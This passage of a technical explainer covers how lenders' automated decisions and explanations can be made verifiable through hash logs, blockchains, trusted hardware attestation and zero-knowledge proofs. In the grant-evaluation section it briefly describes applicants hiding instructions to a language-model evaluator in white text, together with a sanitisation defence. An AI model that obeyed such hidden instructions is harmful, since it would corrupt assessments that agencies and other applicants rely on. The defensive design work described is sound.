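| Hashes of the four records | 12, 45, 83, 27 | 12, 45, **84**, 27 |
| Hashes of the two pairs | 51, 38 | 51, **41** |
| Root | 19 | **40** |

The regulator has 19 on file, so it knows that someone has changed the log.

The applicant who received the third record can check that it is in the log without seeing anyone else's. The lender gives her two numbers, 27 and 51. She hashes her copy to get 83, combines that with 27 to get 38, and combines 51 with 38 to get 19. For a log with a million records she would need only 20 numbers.

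The next day, the lender adds four more records, which combine to 60. The new root is 3 × 19 + 7 × 60 = 477, so 77. If the lender gives the regulator the 60, the regulator can confirm that the new log contains the old one unchanged. This is what makes the log *append-only*. (The toy rule has only 100 possible results, so a cheat could easily find a different record that leads to 19. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can do this in practice.)

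All of this requires someone outside the lender to keep the roots. If the lender has the only copy, it can edit a record, rebuild the tree and replace the root. It could also give the regulator and the applicant different roots, so the two need a way to compare what they received. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) mention certificate transparency as a successful example of a public log. It lists the certificates that websites use to prove their identity and lets anyone audit them.

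### Explanations on a blockchain

Some researchers would keep the log on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers so that no single company can rewrite it. Malhotra, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Blockchain Based Audit Trailing of XAI Decisions*, worry that a company might alter its stored explanations after an accident to avoid a penalty. Because storage on the Ethereum blockchain is limited, they put each explanation in IPFS, a file-sharing network that finds files by their hashes. They record the explanation's hash on Ethereum, where a program called a smart contract manages storage and retrieval.

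The group later turned this into two systems. BXAI uses the same combination of Ethereum, a smart contract and IPFS. BdXAI instead keeps the records in a database shared across a network of computers, so a regulator can search them. The group compared the two on time, cost and ease of searching, and left the choice to users.

Anyone who knows the address of an unencrypted file on IPFS can fetch it, which is a problem for a letter about someone's finances. *DeFi TrustBoost* (Sachan and Fickett, 2025) describes a design for small-business loans that keeps the explanation encrypted in the lender's own cloud storage. The blockchain holds only the customer's ID, the date and time, and the explanation's hash. To check a decision, an auditor decrypts the explanation, hashes it and compares the result with the hash on the blockchain. Sachan and Fickett tested this by altering between 2% and 20% of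 the stored files.

Their design also deals with European law, which gives people a right to have their personal data deleted in some circumstances. Nobody can delete anything from a blockchain, but if the explanation is stored elsewhere, the lender can delete it and leave only its hash on the blockchain. If the explanation is made of standard phrases, however, outsiders could guess its wording and check the guess against the hash. The lender should therefore publish a commitment, which is a hash of the explanation combined with a random string, and delete the string along with the explanation.

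*Blockchain-assisted explainable decision traces (BAXDT)* describes a similar system from 2025, tested with up to 20,000 records and on a public Ethereum test network. The technology works, but a lender that already answers to a regulator could protect against later edits just as well by sending the regulator one root a day. A blockchain is more useful when several organisations share records and don't trust any one of them to keep the log.

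### Evidence packets

In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) want lenders to commit themselves before they make any decisions. They argue that a lender accused of discrimination can currently search for the explanation method that makes it look least biased. It can also claim that its model was really using education or postcode, and nobody can prove otherwise.

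Under their proposal, the lender first publishes a diagram of what affects what. An arrow from sex to income and another from income to the decision would show that sex can affect the decision through income. The lender marks each route as acceptable or unacceptable. Every decision then comes with a signed packet, which contains:

- the applicant's data and the model's prediction
- how much each route in the diagram contributed
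- a description of how the decision would have differed if, for example, the applicant's sex had been different
- the time, the model's identifier, the policy version and the hash of the diagram.

The packet hashes go into Merkle trees that combine 32 hashes at a time instead of two, and each signed root includes the hash of the one before. Kareem and Çeliktaş say that an auditor would need three hashes to check one packet out of 10,000, but three is the number of levels in the tree. At each level the auditor needs all the other hashes in the group, up to 71 in total. With an ordinary tree that combines hashes in pairs, the auditor would need 14.

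A lender can still publish a misleading diagram. Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated applicants for a lender that discriminated directly by sex. They measured the share of decisions that would change if an applicant's sex changed but affected the decision only through unacceptable routes. With the correct diagram, the share was 43%. When they removed the direct arrow from sex to the decision, the measured share fell to 1.2%, about the same as for a lender that did not discriminate.

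So a dishonest lender could leave that arrow out of its diagram and produce thousands of properly signed packets that showed almost no discrimination. But it would have to publish the diagram first, and a regulator could ask why the arrow was missing. Kareem and Çeliktaş assume that the organisation issuing the packets is honest, and leave checking its calculations to future work.

### What government agencies recommend

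In May 2025, security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the US National Security Agency and the FBI, published joint guidance on protecting the data used in AI systems. The text from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends many of the same tools. Organisations should:

- keep a signed, append-only database of where their data came from and every change to them
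- sign the original data, and have whoever makes a later change sign the new version
- use signature methods that can withstand quantum computers
- hash data to detect changes in storage or transmission
- check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop and investigate if the check fails.

The agencies illustrate why hashes matter with large image collections, which are often just lists of web addresses. When the owner of an address lets it expire, someone else can buy it and put up different images. According to the guidance, gaining control of enough images to corrupt a model can cost about $1,000, and in one case only $60. If the people who compile the list include a hash of each image, anyone who downloads the collection can discard images that have changed.

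The guidance is voluntary advice for organisations that want to protect their own systems. A lender that followed it would have a good record of its reference data, including who changed them and when. The guidance does not recommend that the lender show this record to an applicant.

### The loan case a year later

For the loan applicant who scored 602, a signed record of the explanation could contain:

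| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused; score 602; pass mark 620 |
| Model | Hash of the model file |
| Applicant's record | Hash of the application; credit report signed by the bureau |
| Reference data | Hash of the file, in which 20% of people had a late payment |
| Random draws | The seed, if the software used one |
| Settings | SHAP version; number of samples; number of reasons to print |
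| Explanation | Late payment −40; credit use −18; text of the letter |
| Time and signature | 3 March 2026, 14:02; signed by the lender |

The lender sends the applicant a copy of the record with the letter, adds the record's hash to its log, and gives the regulator the log's root hash for that day. A year later, the applicant complains and an auditor asks for the files.

By then, the lender may prefer the reference data in which 90% of people had a late payment, which would reduce the late payment's contribution from −40 to −5. If it hands over that file or a newer model, the hash will not match. If it edits the credit report, the bureau's signature will also fail. If it writes a new record and dates it 3 March 2026, the record will not be in that day's log. If it deletes the original record, the applicant can use her copy to prove that it was there.

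The auditor can also run SHAP again with the same model, data, seed and settings. If the result is not −40 and −18, the lender's explanation was wrong from the start. This works only if the lender kept the files, because nobody can recreate a lost file from its hash.

The record would not expose anything the lender did before signing it. The lender could have picked the 90% file, or tried 50 seeds and recorded the most convenient one. The record also would not expose a mistake in the bureau's report. The lender could prevent some of these suspicions by publishing the hash of its reference data in January, before it knew who would apply, and by taking its seeds from a public source such as a lottery draw.

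The lender could also have used one model to refuse the applicant, but recorded a different model and run SHAP on that. All the hashes and signatures would be valid, and the auditor would get −40 and −18 again.

### Does the record prove that the model ran?

Allen and colleagues argue that a blockchain record that model X received input Y and gave output Z does not prove that anyone ran model X. Proving it requires trusted hardware or cryptography that takes a lot of computation. They see a more basic problem in that, even with this proof, the record would not show that model X deserves trust. Their survey comes from a blockchain research group, so they have no general dislike of the technology. They think blockchains are useful for publishing the hashes of openly available models, so that people who download one can check that their copy is unmodified.

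They raise similar doubts about records of training data. A list of datasets does not prove that the developer used them. Even a complete and accurate list would not determine how the model behaves, since this also depends on how the developer trained it. And because training usually involves randomness, an auditor who repeated it would probably get a different model. Atlas avoids having to repeat training by recording each step as it happens, but this relies on trusted hardware.

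One argument for signed records is that they commit the lender to a single account of its decision, even without proof that the model ran. Without a record, the lender can wait to find out what the applicant or the regulator already knows before it explains itself. A signed record identifies a model in writing, so an auditor can test that model against the lender's other decisions.

Signed records make it harder for a lender to record the wrong model. Suppose the recorded model would have given a different decision from the model actually used for 1% of applicants. If an auditor runs the recorded model on $k$ randomly chosen cases, the chance of finding no contradiction is $0.99^k$. For 300 cases that is about 5%, so the auditor would catch the lender about 95% of the time. Comparing exact scores would expose the difference in fewer cases. The lender could attribute the contradictions to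 loan officers, but then it would have to include those officers in its records. An employee or an internal email could also reveal which model the lender used, and each signed record would then be evidence against the lender.

Still, the reply fails when two models make the same decisions for different reasons. Suppose the real model takes 50 points from everyone in a certain postcode, and the recorded model takes 50 points from everyone who earns less than $30,000. If all the applicants from that postcode earn less than $30,000 and nobody else does, both models give every applicant the same score. But SHAP also runs the model on made-up combinations, such as a high earner from that postcode, and there the models differ. It would therefore attribute the lost points to postcode for the real model and to low income for the recorded one. In real data the two groups rarely match exactly, and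 an auditor with enough cases might find a high earner from the postcode. Without such a mismatch, checking the records against past decisions would never reveal the switch, and the auditor would need evidence of which model the lender's computer had run.

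## The case for trusted hardware

A lender that signs its records can still use one model to refuse an applicant and record that it used another. Supporters of trusted hardware want the evidence to come from the processor instead of the lender. Intel and AMD sell server processors with a trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of isolated area that Atlas uses. Even the machine's operating system cannot interfere with a program running there. The processor signs its attestations with a secret key it holds, which the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

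The main attraction of a TEE is that it can run nearly any program. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) argue in *LAMINATOR* that zero-knowledge proofs are slow for neural networks and cover only the kinds of calculation each proof system supports. With a TEE, a lender can keep its existing Python code, including its SHAP software.

Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect part of a single program's memory. Others, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, so an ordinary operating system can run inside. Nvidia's H100, a chip for running large AI models, also has a TEE.

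### Remote attestation

Suppose an auditor wants proof of how the lender computed an explanation. With a TEE, this takes six steps:

1. The auditor sends the lender a long random number, called a challenge.
2. The lender loads the explanation program into the TEE. The processor hashes the program before it starts. This hash is the program's *measurement*.
3. The program reads its inputs and hashes them.
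4. It computes the explanation and hashes that too.
5. It passes the hashes and the challenge to the processor, which adds the measurement and signs everything together.
6. The lender sends the auditor the explanation and the signed attestation.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic form of an attestation as a signature on the program's hash and the challenge. With the inputs and output added, it becomes

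$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{k}\big(h(\text{program}),\; n,\; h(\text{inputs}),\; h(\text{output})\big)$$

where $k$ is the processor's secret key, $n$ is the challenge and $h$ is a hash function.

The auditor first checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, which shows that the key belongs to a real Intel or AMD chip and not to software imitating one. The auditor also checks that the attestation contains the challenge they sent, because otherwise the lender may be reusing an old attestation. The output hash must match the explanation, and the measurement must match a program the auditor trusts.

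That last check takes the most work. A measurement identifies a program without revealing what it does, so someone has to read the source code, check that it computes SHAP correctly and doesn't drop awkward reasons, and work out its expected measurement. Duddu and Järvinen's team suggest that endorsers issue certificates stating what each program may attest to. If an endorser misses a bug, the attestation will still be valid, because it confirms only that the approved program ran.

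The processor itself hashes only the program. It relies on the program to hash the inputs and output honestly.

### Laminator

Technology companies publish "model cards" and "datasheets" that describe their models and training data, and readers have to take the contents on trust. Duddu and colleagues propose adding *inference cards*, which describe a single use of a model. An inference card could state that a particular model gave the loan applicant's record a score of 602, and could also show that an explanation came from the same run.

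Laminator is their software for making all these cards verifiable. It runs on Intel's SGX, and its attestation for an inference card is

$$\text{Sign}\big(\text{'IOAtt'},\; h(M),\; h(I),\; h(O)\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, $I$ the input and $O$ the output. The label IOAtt, for input-model-output attestation, tells the auditor that the program computed $O = M(I)$. The lender can't change the 602 afterwards, deny that its model produced it, or claim that the model gave this record some other score.

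The model is stored on a disk that the lender controls, so a dishonest lender could supply the approved model when the program hashes the file and a different one when the program reopens it for the calculation. Laminator prevents this by changing the function that Python uses to open files. The new version hashes the file while copying it into the TEE's protected memory. The rest of the program uses that copy, so later changes to the disk have no effect. For a folder of files, Laminator checks each file against a list of hashes, and a single hash of that list represents the whole folder.

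Laminator can also attest to how someone trained a model, how accurate it is, and how differently it treats two groups. An auditor can link these attestations by matching their hashes, and can add certificates from outside organisations for facts that a processor has no way of knowing, such as where a dataset came from. For example, an auditor might receive:

- a certificate from a standards body, stating that the file with hash 7c1e is its official set of test applicants
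- an attestation that model 93ab refuses 31% of the women and 29% of the men in file 7c1e
- an attestation that model 93ab gave record 5d20 a score of 602.

Together, these show that the model that scored the applicant has a two-percentage-point gap on a test set the lender did not choose.

Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. They did not build a version for explanations, and wrote only that explanations "will be handled like" the attestation for an input, model and output. One small practical obstacle is that Laminator's verifier doesn't accept decimal numbers, because different computers may round them differently, so a SHAP value of −39.7 would have to be stored as text.

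### What a loan attestation would have to bind

An explanation has more inputs than a prediction. If the attestation covered only the model, the applicant's record and the explanation, the lender could play down the late payment by switching to the reference data in which 90% of people had one, and the attestation would still be valid.

In the notation used earlier, where the explanation is $e = g(f, x, B, r, s)$, a full attestation would look something like this:

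$$\text{Sign}_k\big(h(P),\, n,\, h(f),\, h(x),\, h(B),\, r,\, h(s),\, f(x),\, h(e),\, t\big)$$

Here $P$ is the program that computes both the score and the explanation, and $t$ is the time. Leaving out any of the main items would give the lender an opening:

| If the attestation left out | The lender could |
|---|---|
| The program, $P$ | Use a version of SHAP that deletes an awkward reason |
| The model, $f$ | Explain a different model |
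| The applicant's record, $x$ | Explain a record with an extra late payment |
| The reference data, $B$ | Pick a comparison group that hides the late payment |
| The random draws, $r$ | Deny having chosen a convenient seed |
| The settings, $s$ | Claim that it had always printed only one reason |
| The score, $f(x)$ | Explain a score that the applicant never received |

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a similar list for language models, which includes the model, the settings for choosing words, the surrounding software, the time, and any rules that alter the model's answers before they reach the user. Camargo proves that a model with such a rule can behave exactly like a different model without one, so nobody can distinguish the two by their answers alone. A lender might have a rule that subtracts 50 points from the model's score for certain postcodes. That rule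 would have to be part of $P$, or SHAP would explain the score before the deduction.

Even a complete attestation does not show that the lender ran the program only once. *ExclaveFL* (2024), which describes a system for organisations that train a model together, defines its attestations as proof of "at least one execution". So a lender could run the program with 50 different seeds and send the explanation it liked best. To prevent this, the program could calculate the seed from the applicant's record and a random number that the regulator published that day, so that every run for that applicant used the same seed. As with signed records, the lender would also have to publish the hash of its reference data in advance.

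The lender could also make the decision outside the TEE. The previous section described two models, one that penalises a postcode and one that penalises low income. If they give every applicant the same score, the lender could use the postcode model to refuse people and then run the income model inside the TEE to produce the explanations. An attestation would prove that the income model ran, but not that the lender used it to decide.

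A regulator could deal with this by recognising a refusal only if the lender had an attestation of the score before deciding. The lender would then have to follow the income model whenever the two models disagreed about an applicant.

### From the submitted file to the evaluated file

Applicants usually submit forms and documents, which the lender converts into a record that its model can read. An attestation that covers only the record doesn't show whether the lender converted the originals properly.

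*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses this problem for public agencies that use language models to help assess research proposals. The agency wants to keep its model and scoring guide secret so that applicants can't tailor proposals to them. Applicants want to know that the agency read the whole proposal and used the model it said it would. Some applicants may also cheat by hiding instructions to the model in their documents, for example in white text on a white background.

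Under Bicakci's design, software first cleans the proposal by removing hidden text and recording anything suspicious. The evaluation then runs inside a TEE, which signs a bundle containing:

- the hash of the file that the applicant submitted
- the hash of the cleaned text
- the hash of everything the model read, including its instructions and scoring guide
- the measurement of the program, model and scoring guide
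- the evaluation and its hash
- a timestamp from an outside authority.

An applicant can hash her own copy of the proposal and compare the hash with the first item. An auditor can compare the measurement with a signed list of approved versions, which the agency published when it adopted the policy. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to maintain this list, since an agency that maintains its own has a conflict of interest.

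The weak point is that the cleaning takes place outside the TEE. If the cleaning software left out a paragraph that would have raised the score, both file hashes would still be correct. Bicakci answers that the cleaning follows fixed rules, so an auditor with the original file can repeat it and compare the results. A lender could do the same with a loan application. If the applicant wrote that she earned $4,500 a month, the auditor could check that the model received an annual income of $54,000.

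The bundle also covers only the AI's evaluation, not the final decision, which a human panel makes. A lender whose loan officers can overrule the model would have the same gap. Bicakci has not built the system and describes its aim as deliberately narrow. The system would not show that the model was unbiased or that the scoring guide was sensible.

### Large language models

Laminator runs on an ordinary processor and needs its files to fit in the TEE's memory. That works for a typical credit model, but large language models need specialised chips, and their training data can take up hundreds of gigabytes. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Laminator, extends the approach to these models by combining Intel's TDX with an Nvidia H100. Each chip attests to its own configuration. If the lender used a chip without a TEE, the auditor would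 notice that the Nvidia part of the attestation was missing.

To deal with large datasets, PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it from disk. Training programs usually read records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. So PAL\*M multiplies the hashes together, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. In a toy version, we can divide each product by 101 and keep the remainder. If three records have the hashes 5, 7 and 12, the result is 5 × 7 × 12 = 420, which leaves 16. Reading them as 12, 5 and 7 also gives 16. If someone changes the second record so that its hash is 8, the result is 480, which leaves 76. (The real system uses a prime number 2,048 bits long instead of 101.)

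PAL\*M includes each record's position in its hash, so that nobody can pass off one record as another. It can also attest that this hash and an ordinary one came from the same dataset, which would be useful if a regulator had only the ordinary hash on file. Most lenders would not need any of this for their reference data, since a few thousand loan records easily fit in memory.

Another of PAL\*M's attestations may be more useful to lenders. It covers data preparation and binds the hash of the original dataset to the hash of the processed one. Bicakci's cleaning step could run inside the TEE in the same way, so an auditor would not have to repeat it.

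For a chatbot, PAL\*M can bind an answer to the model, the question and the earlier conversation. If an applicant asked a lender's chatbot why it had refused her loan, she could keep the attestation and give it to an auditor later. The attestation would prove that the model wrote the answer, but not that the answer was true, since a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

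The prototype worked with three language models of about 4 to 8 billion weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues also used a program for analysing security protocols to confirm that a dishonest provider could not forge or reuse an attestation, assuming the hardware was sound.

Google and Amazon both rent out machines with TEEs, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither offers this protection through its standard service for querying AI models. A lender that used Google's Gemini through that service to write its refusal letters would therefore have no attestation to show. According to Bicakci, Microsoft does have a service that runs a language model inside a TEE and lets outsiders check which version it uses.

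### Tampering while the program runs

The processor measures a program before it starts. If someone exploits a bug to change what the program does while it is running, the measurement stays the same. The program might then report the hash of one model and use another. Such bugs are common in widely used machine-learning software, according to *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the PAL\*M team.

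Suppose the lender has a postcode model and an income model in the same TEE, and the auditor asks for a score from the income model. An attacker uses a bug to make the postcode model write the score instead. Both models were part of the approved program, so an ordinary attestation would look normal.

The paper presents EVOLVE, a system that would detect this. Before the lender installs the program, a modified compiler changes it so that a small piece of software, the monitor, checks every attempt to write to memory, except to temporary storage well away from anything important. The monitor also checks jumps to other parts of the program whose destination is not fixed in advance.

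When the auditor's request arrives, the monitor stores the input and marks the income model as the only one allowed to write the output. The two models may share some code, such as a library for neural networks. The monitor treats this code as part of the income model until the run is over. It keeps four flags, which only it can change:

| Flag | Set to 1 if |
|---|---|
| Begin | The request was valid and the model started |
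| Finish | The model ran to the end |
| Writes | Nothing else wrote to the output, and nothing tried to change the input, monitor or flags |
| Jumps | The program did not jump to a model or part of the monitor that was off limits |

The processor signs the flags together with the input, output and challenge. If the postcode model writes the score, the "writes" flag changes to 0. The auditor should reject the result if any flag is 0, even if the score looks right.

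EVOLVE checks which code wrote the output, but not whether the output is correct. If the income model's code has a mistake, all four flags can still be 1. The team mathematically verified the monitor's basic checks, but not the whole monitor.

EVOLVE was tested on decision trees and small neural networks, the largest of which took up 29 megabytes. Many credit models are no bigger than that. But the test programs ran without an ordinary operating system, which Python software for SHAP would normally need. A lender that wanted to protect its explanations this way would probably have to rewrite that software, and would lose some of the convenience that makes TEEs attractive. EVOLVE also can't monitor what happens on a separate chip like the H100, so it does not yet work for large language models.

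### Trusting the chip maker

With a TEE, an auditor does not have to trust the lender's software or staff, but does have to trust the processor's manufacturer to design the chip properly, keep its own signing keys secret, and issue certificates only to genuine chips. According to Bicakci, the auditor must also trust the TEE's built-in software and the service that checks attestations. He suggests using TEEs from more than one manufacturer for important decisions, and thinks some governments may be able to forge attestations.

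People without a government's resources can forge attestations. In October 2025, SecurityWeek and The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech had used physical access to servers to extract secret attestation keys, some from fully updated machines.

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan a fix for this kind of attack, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel likewise said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such attacks were out of scope.

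This position is reasonable for a company that rents a server in a guarded data centre and mainly worries about hackers. It is less reassuring for a loan applicant whose lender owns the server, because the lender has the strongest reason to forge an attestation and can open the machine whenever it likes.

Most of the other known attacks on TEEs are less relevant here, because they reveal secrets without changing results. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes one that could let a dishonest cloud company learn about the data inside a TEE by observing how a program uses memory. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its advice. Duddu and colleagues point out that leaks of the model or training data do not make Laminator's attestations false. A leaked attestation key could make them false, but Duddu and colleagues consider that the manufacturer's responsibility.

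*ExclaveFL* goes further and removes every secret except the attestation key. It keeps that key in a separate security chip, where it is harder to steal by observing the main processor. But the TEE no longer hides the model or the applicants' data from whoever runs the machine, so a lender might not want to use this design on a rented server.

For now, the simplest precaution may be to keep lenders away from the hardware. A regulator could require them to compute their explanations on a cloud company's servers, and accept attestations only from a list of specific machines there. Otherwise, a lender could buy its own server, extract the key and sign whatever it liked. To extract the key from a listed machine, it would need help from someone inside the data centre.

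## The case for zero-knowledge proofs

With trusted hardware, a loan applicant still has to trust a chip maker such as Intel or AMD. Supporters of zero-knowledge proofs think she should not have to trust the chip maker or the lender, and they want each refusal letter to come with a proof that anyone can check. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) compares such proofs with trusted hardware, repeated computation and statistical tests, and argues that only the proofs give a guarantee that depends on cryptographic assumptions alone.

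The lender may also have good reasons to keep its model secret. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) describes several situations in which people have to reveal more than they want to. For example, loan applicants hand over personal information to show that they qualify, and regulators that publish their algorithms make those algorithms easier to evade. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) makes the same argument about AI companies, which must submit to audits but want to protect their models and data.

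### How a proof can reveal nothing

A zero-knowledge proof has a prover, here the lender, and a verifier, here the applicant or an auditor. A small example shows how the prover can convince the verifier without giving away a secret. All the sums use remainders after division by 23, so 128 counts as 13, because 128 = 5 × 23 + 13. The lender's secret is 7, and it has published $2^7$, which is 13. To prove that it knows the secret:

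1. The lender picks a random number, say 4, and sends $2^4 = 16$.
2. The applicant replies with a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The lender works out 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. In this arithmetic the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so it subtracts 22 and sends 3.
4. The applicant checks that $2^3$ equals $16 \times 13^3$. Both are 8.

The proof has three properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover always passes, here because $2^{4 + 3 \times 7}$ equals $2^4 \times (2^7)^3$.

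*Soundness* means that a dishonest prover almost never passes. A lender that doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one challenge, because if it could answer two different challenges after sending the same first number, it could work out the secret from the difference between its answers. So it has a 1 in 11 chance of passing, and real systems use numbers so large that the chance is negligible.

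*Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. The applicant ends up with the numbers 16, 3 and 3. She could have made up a list like this herself, by choosing the challenge and answer first and working backwards to the first number, so the list can't tell her anything about the secret. (With numbers this small, she could find the 7 by trying every power of 2.)

The lender can also replace the applicant's challenge with a hash of its own first message, since it cannot predict the hash. It can then send the finished proof with the letter for anyone to check later.

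Proofs about models are far more complicated, but they have the same three properties. Someone first has to write the model's calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers, called a *circuit*. For its simple scoring formula, the lender would prove that it knows three numbers $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ that match its published commitment, and that $b - w_1 \times 1 - w_2 \times 0.8 = 602$. The applicant knows that she had a late payment, used 80% of her credit limit and scored 602, but she doesn't learn that the three numbers are 700, 50 and 60.

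However, three applicants with sufficiently different records could solve for all three numbers by comparing their scores. Zero knowledge guarantees that the proof reveals nothing extra, but it doesn't prevent people from working out the model from its results.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) is the usual starting point for using these tools on automated decisions. It concerns computers that approve loans, choose taxpayers to audit, and grant or refuse visas. According to a talk with the same title, hardly anyone reviews such decisions for correctness or fairness. The talk presents a "commit-and-prove" method, in which an organisation commits to its decision rule, then proves that it followed the rule in each case. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs in this way to build an audit log that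 the public can check.

### ExpProof

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) extend the method to explanations in *ExpProof*. They consider a bank that would rather give a refused applicant an explanation she can't contest than a true one that could help her prove discrimination in court. The bank might use one model for the decision and another for the explanation, or run a doctored version of LIME. But they assume that the bank trained its model honestly, doesn't know in advance who will apply, and uses honestly chosen, public LIME settings.

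Before it receives any applications, the lender commits to the model's weights and to a random number. The model's general design, such as its number of layers, is public. All applicants need to see the same commitments, because otherwise the lender could use a different model for each of them. When someone applies, the steps are:

1. The applicant sends her record and a random number of her own.
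2. The lender adds the two random numbers and uses the sum to generate the variations of her record that LIME needs.
3. It gives each variation a weight that depends on its distance from her record.
4. It runs the model on her record and on every variation.
5. It fits LIME's linear model and selects the features with the largest weights.
6. It sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof that covers all of these steps.

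The lender can't control the sampling. Suppose that random numbers run from 0 to 99 and start again at 0 after 99. The lender commits to 37, and then the applicant sends 85. The sum is 122, which counts as 22. Neither knew the other's number when choosing, so neither could aim for 22. If at least one of them chooses at random, the sum is random too.

ExpProof hashes this sum with 1, then with 2, and so on, using Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs. It cuts the hashes into pieces, and each piece determines how far to shift one feature of the applicant's record.

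This stops the lender from trying 50 seeds and keeping the best one. The lender might still cheat by claiming that the connection failed whenever it dislikes the result and asking the applicant for another number. Replacing her number with one that a regulator publishes each day would make this harder.

The distance weights use an exponential function, which a circuit can't easily calculate from additions and multiplications. ExpProof instead looks up the weights in a table calculated in advance, and the lender proves that it used the right row. For example, if the squared distance divided by $\sigma^2$ is 0.5, the table gives a weight of 0.607. Another table converts evenly spread random numbers into ones that follow a bell curve.

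ExpProof proves the predictions using ezkl, an open-source library that turns models into circuits. With 300 variations, the lender has to prove 301 predictions, including the one for the applicant herself. All the predictions use the committed weights, so the lender can't switch models between the decision and the explanation.

### Checking the fit without solving for it

The lender also has to prove that it fitted the linear model properly. LIME's fitting method, the lasso, balances accuracy against simplicity. It looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

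$$P(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,(w \cdot z_i - y_i)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $z_i$ is a variation of the record, $\pi_i$ its distance weight and $y_i$ the model's output for it. A larger $\alpha$ pushes the weights more strongly towards zero.

Software usually finds the minimum of $P$ in many small steps, and proving them all would be slow. The lender can run the steps without proving them, then prove only that the result, $w$, is good enough. It does this with a second formula, called the *dual*, whose value can never be higher than the minimum of $P$. If the difference between $P(w)$ and the dual's value, called the *duality gap*, is small, then $P(w)$ must be close to the minimum.

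Take one feature and one sampled point, with $z = 1$, $y = 10$, a distance weight of 1 and $\alpha = 2$. Then

$$P(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w - 10)^2 + 2|w|, \qquad D(v) = 10v - \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 \quad \text{for } -2 \le v \le 2$$

$D(v)$ can never be higher than $P(w)$, whichever values of $w$ and $v$ the lender chooses. To see this, write $r = 10 - w$. Since $\tfrac{1}{2}(r - v)^2$ can't be negative, $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2$ is at least $rv - \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$. And since $v$ is between −2 and 2, $2|w|$ is at least $wv$. Adding these together gives

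$$P(w) \;\ge\; rv - \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + wv \;=\; 10v - \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 \;=\; D(v)$$

The best weight is 8, where $P$ is 18. Suppose rounding leads an honest lender to report 8.1. It supplies $v = 2$ along with its answer, and the circuit calculates:

| Reported weight | $P(w)$ | $D(2)$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | 18.005 | 18 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 18 | 4.5 |

If the largest permitted gap, $\epsilon$, is 0.01, then 8.1 passes. A lender that reports 5 to make the feature look less important fails, and choosing another $v$ won't help, because $D$ is never higher than 18. The applicant learns that the gap is small enough, but not the value of $v$ or which points the lender sampled.

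A larger $\epsilon$ gives the lender a wider range of weights it can report. At 0.01, it can report any weight from about 7.86 to 8.14. At 5, it could report anything from 4.84 to 11.16. Yadav and colleagues therefore make $\epsilon$ public and say that the applicant or a regulator should ideally choose it.

With several features, the possible error also depends on the sampled points. If two features rise and fall together in the samples, the lender could move weight from one to the other with little effect on the fit. ExpProof shifts each feature separately, so features should rarely move together across 300 variations.

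Finally, the proof covers the selection of features, so the lender can't leave out one with a large weight.

### Variants of LIME and BorderLIME

Yadav and colleagues also looked for versions of LIME that are easier to prove. LIME can draw its variations from a bell curve or evenly from a box around the record, and it can weight them by distance or equally, which gives four variants. The simpler options need smaller proofs.

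All four can fail for someone who is far from the pass mark. Suppose the model outputs only yes or no, and an applicant has a score of 450. All 300 variations of her record may get a "no", in which case LIME cannot determine what mattered.

BorderLIME deals with this by finding a nearby point where the decision changes and running LIME there. It starts at the applicant's record and moves in small steps in several random directions until it finds records that the lender would approve, then uses the closest one. An older method searches in rings around the record, but would require the lender to prove many more predictions.

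The step size matters because large steps might jump over the border and back again. The paper's ideal step size is the largest distance that every applicant could move in any direction without changing their decision, but this could be almost zero if some applicants are right on the border. In the experiments, the team instead tried steps from 0.01 to 0.15 and chose the smallest that found a border for all 50 test records.

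BorderLIME's explanation describes the model's behavior around a hypothetical applicant on the border between approval and refusal, who may be quite different from the real applicant. The explanation is therefore more useful to someone who wants to know what separates refusals from approvals than to someone who wants to know why her own score was so low.

### How faithful the proved explanations are

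The team compared the variants on three datasets: US census records labelled by income (14 features), credit-card customers labelled by whether they defaulted (23 features), and a version of the German Credit data (20 features). They trained small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and random forests of five or six decision trees. For each dataset, they explained the decisions on 50 test records, using 300 variations of each record and reporting the five most important features.

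To measure faithfulness, they drew 1,000 new points near each record and counted how often the linear explanation and the model gave the same decision. The four variants of LIME did about equally well, with heavily overlapping error bars. Bell-curve sampling was slightly better on the credit-card data, which has the most features.

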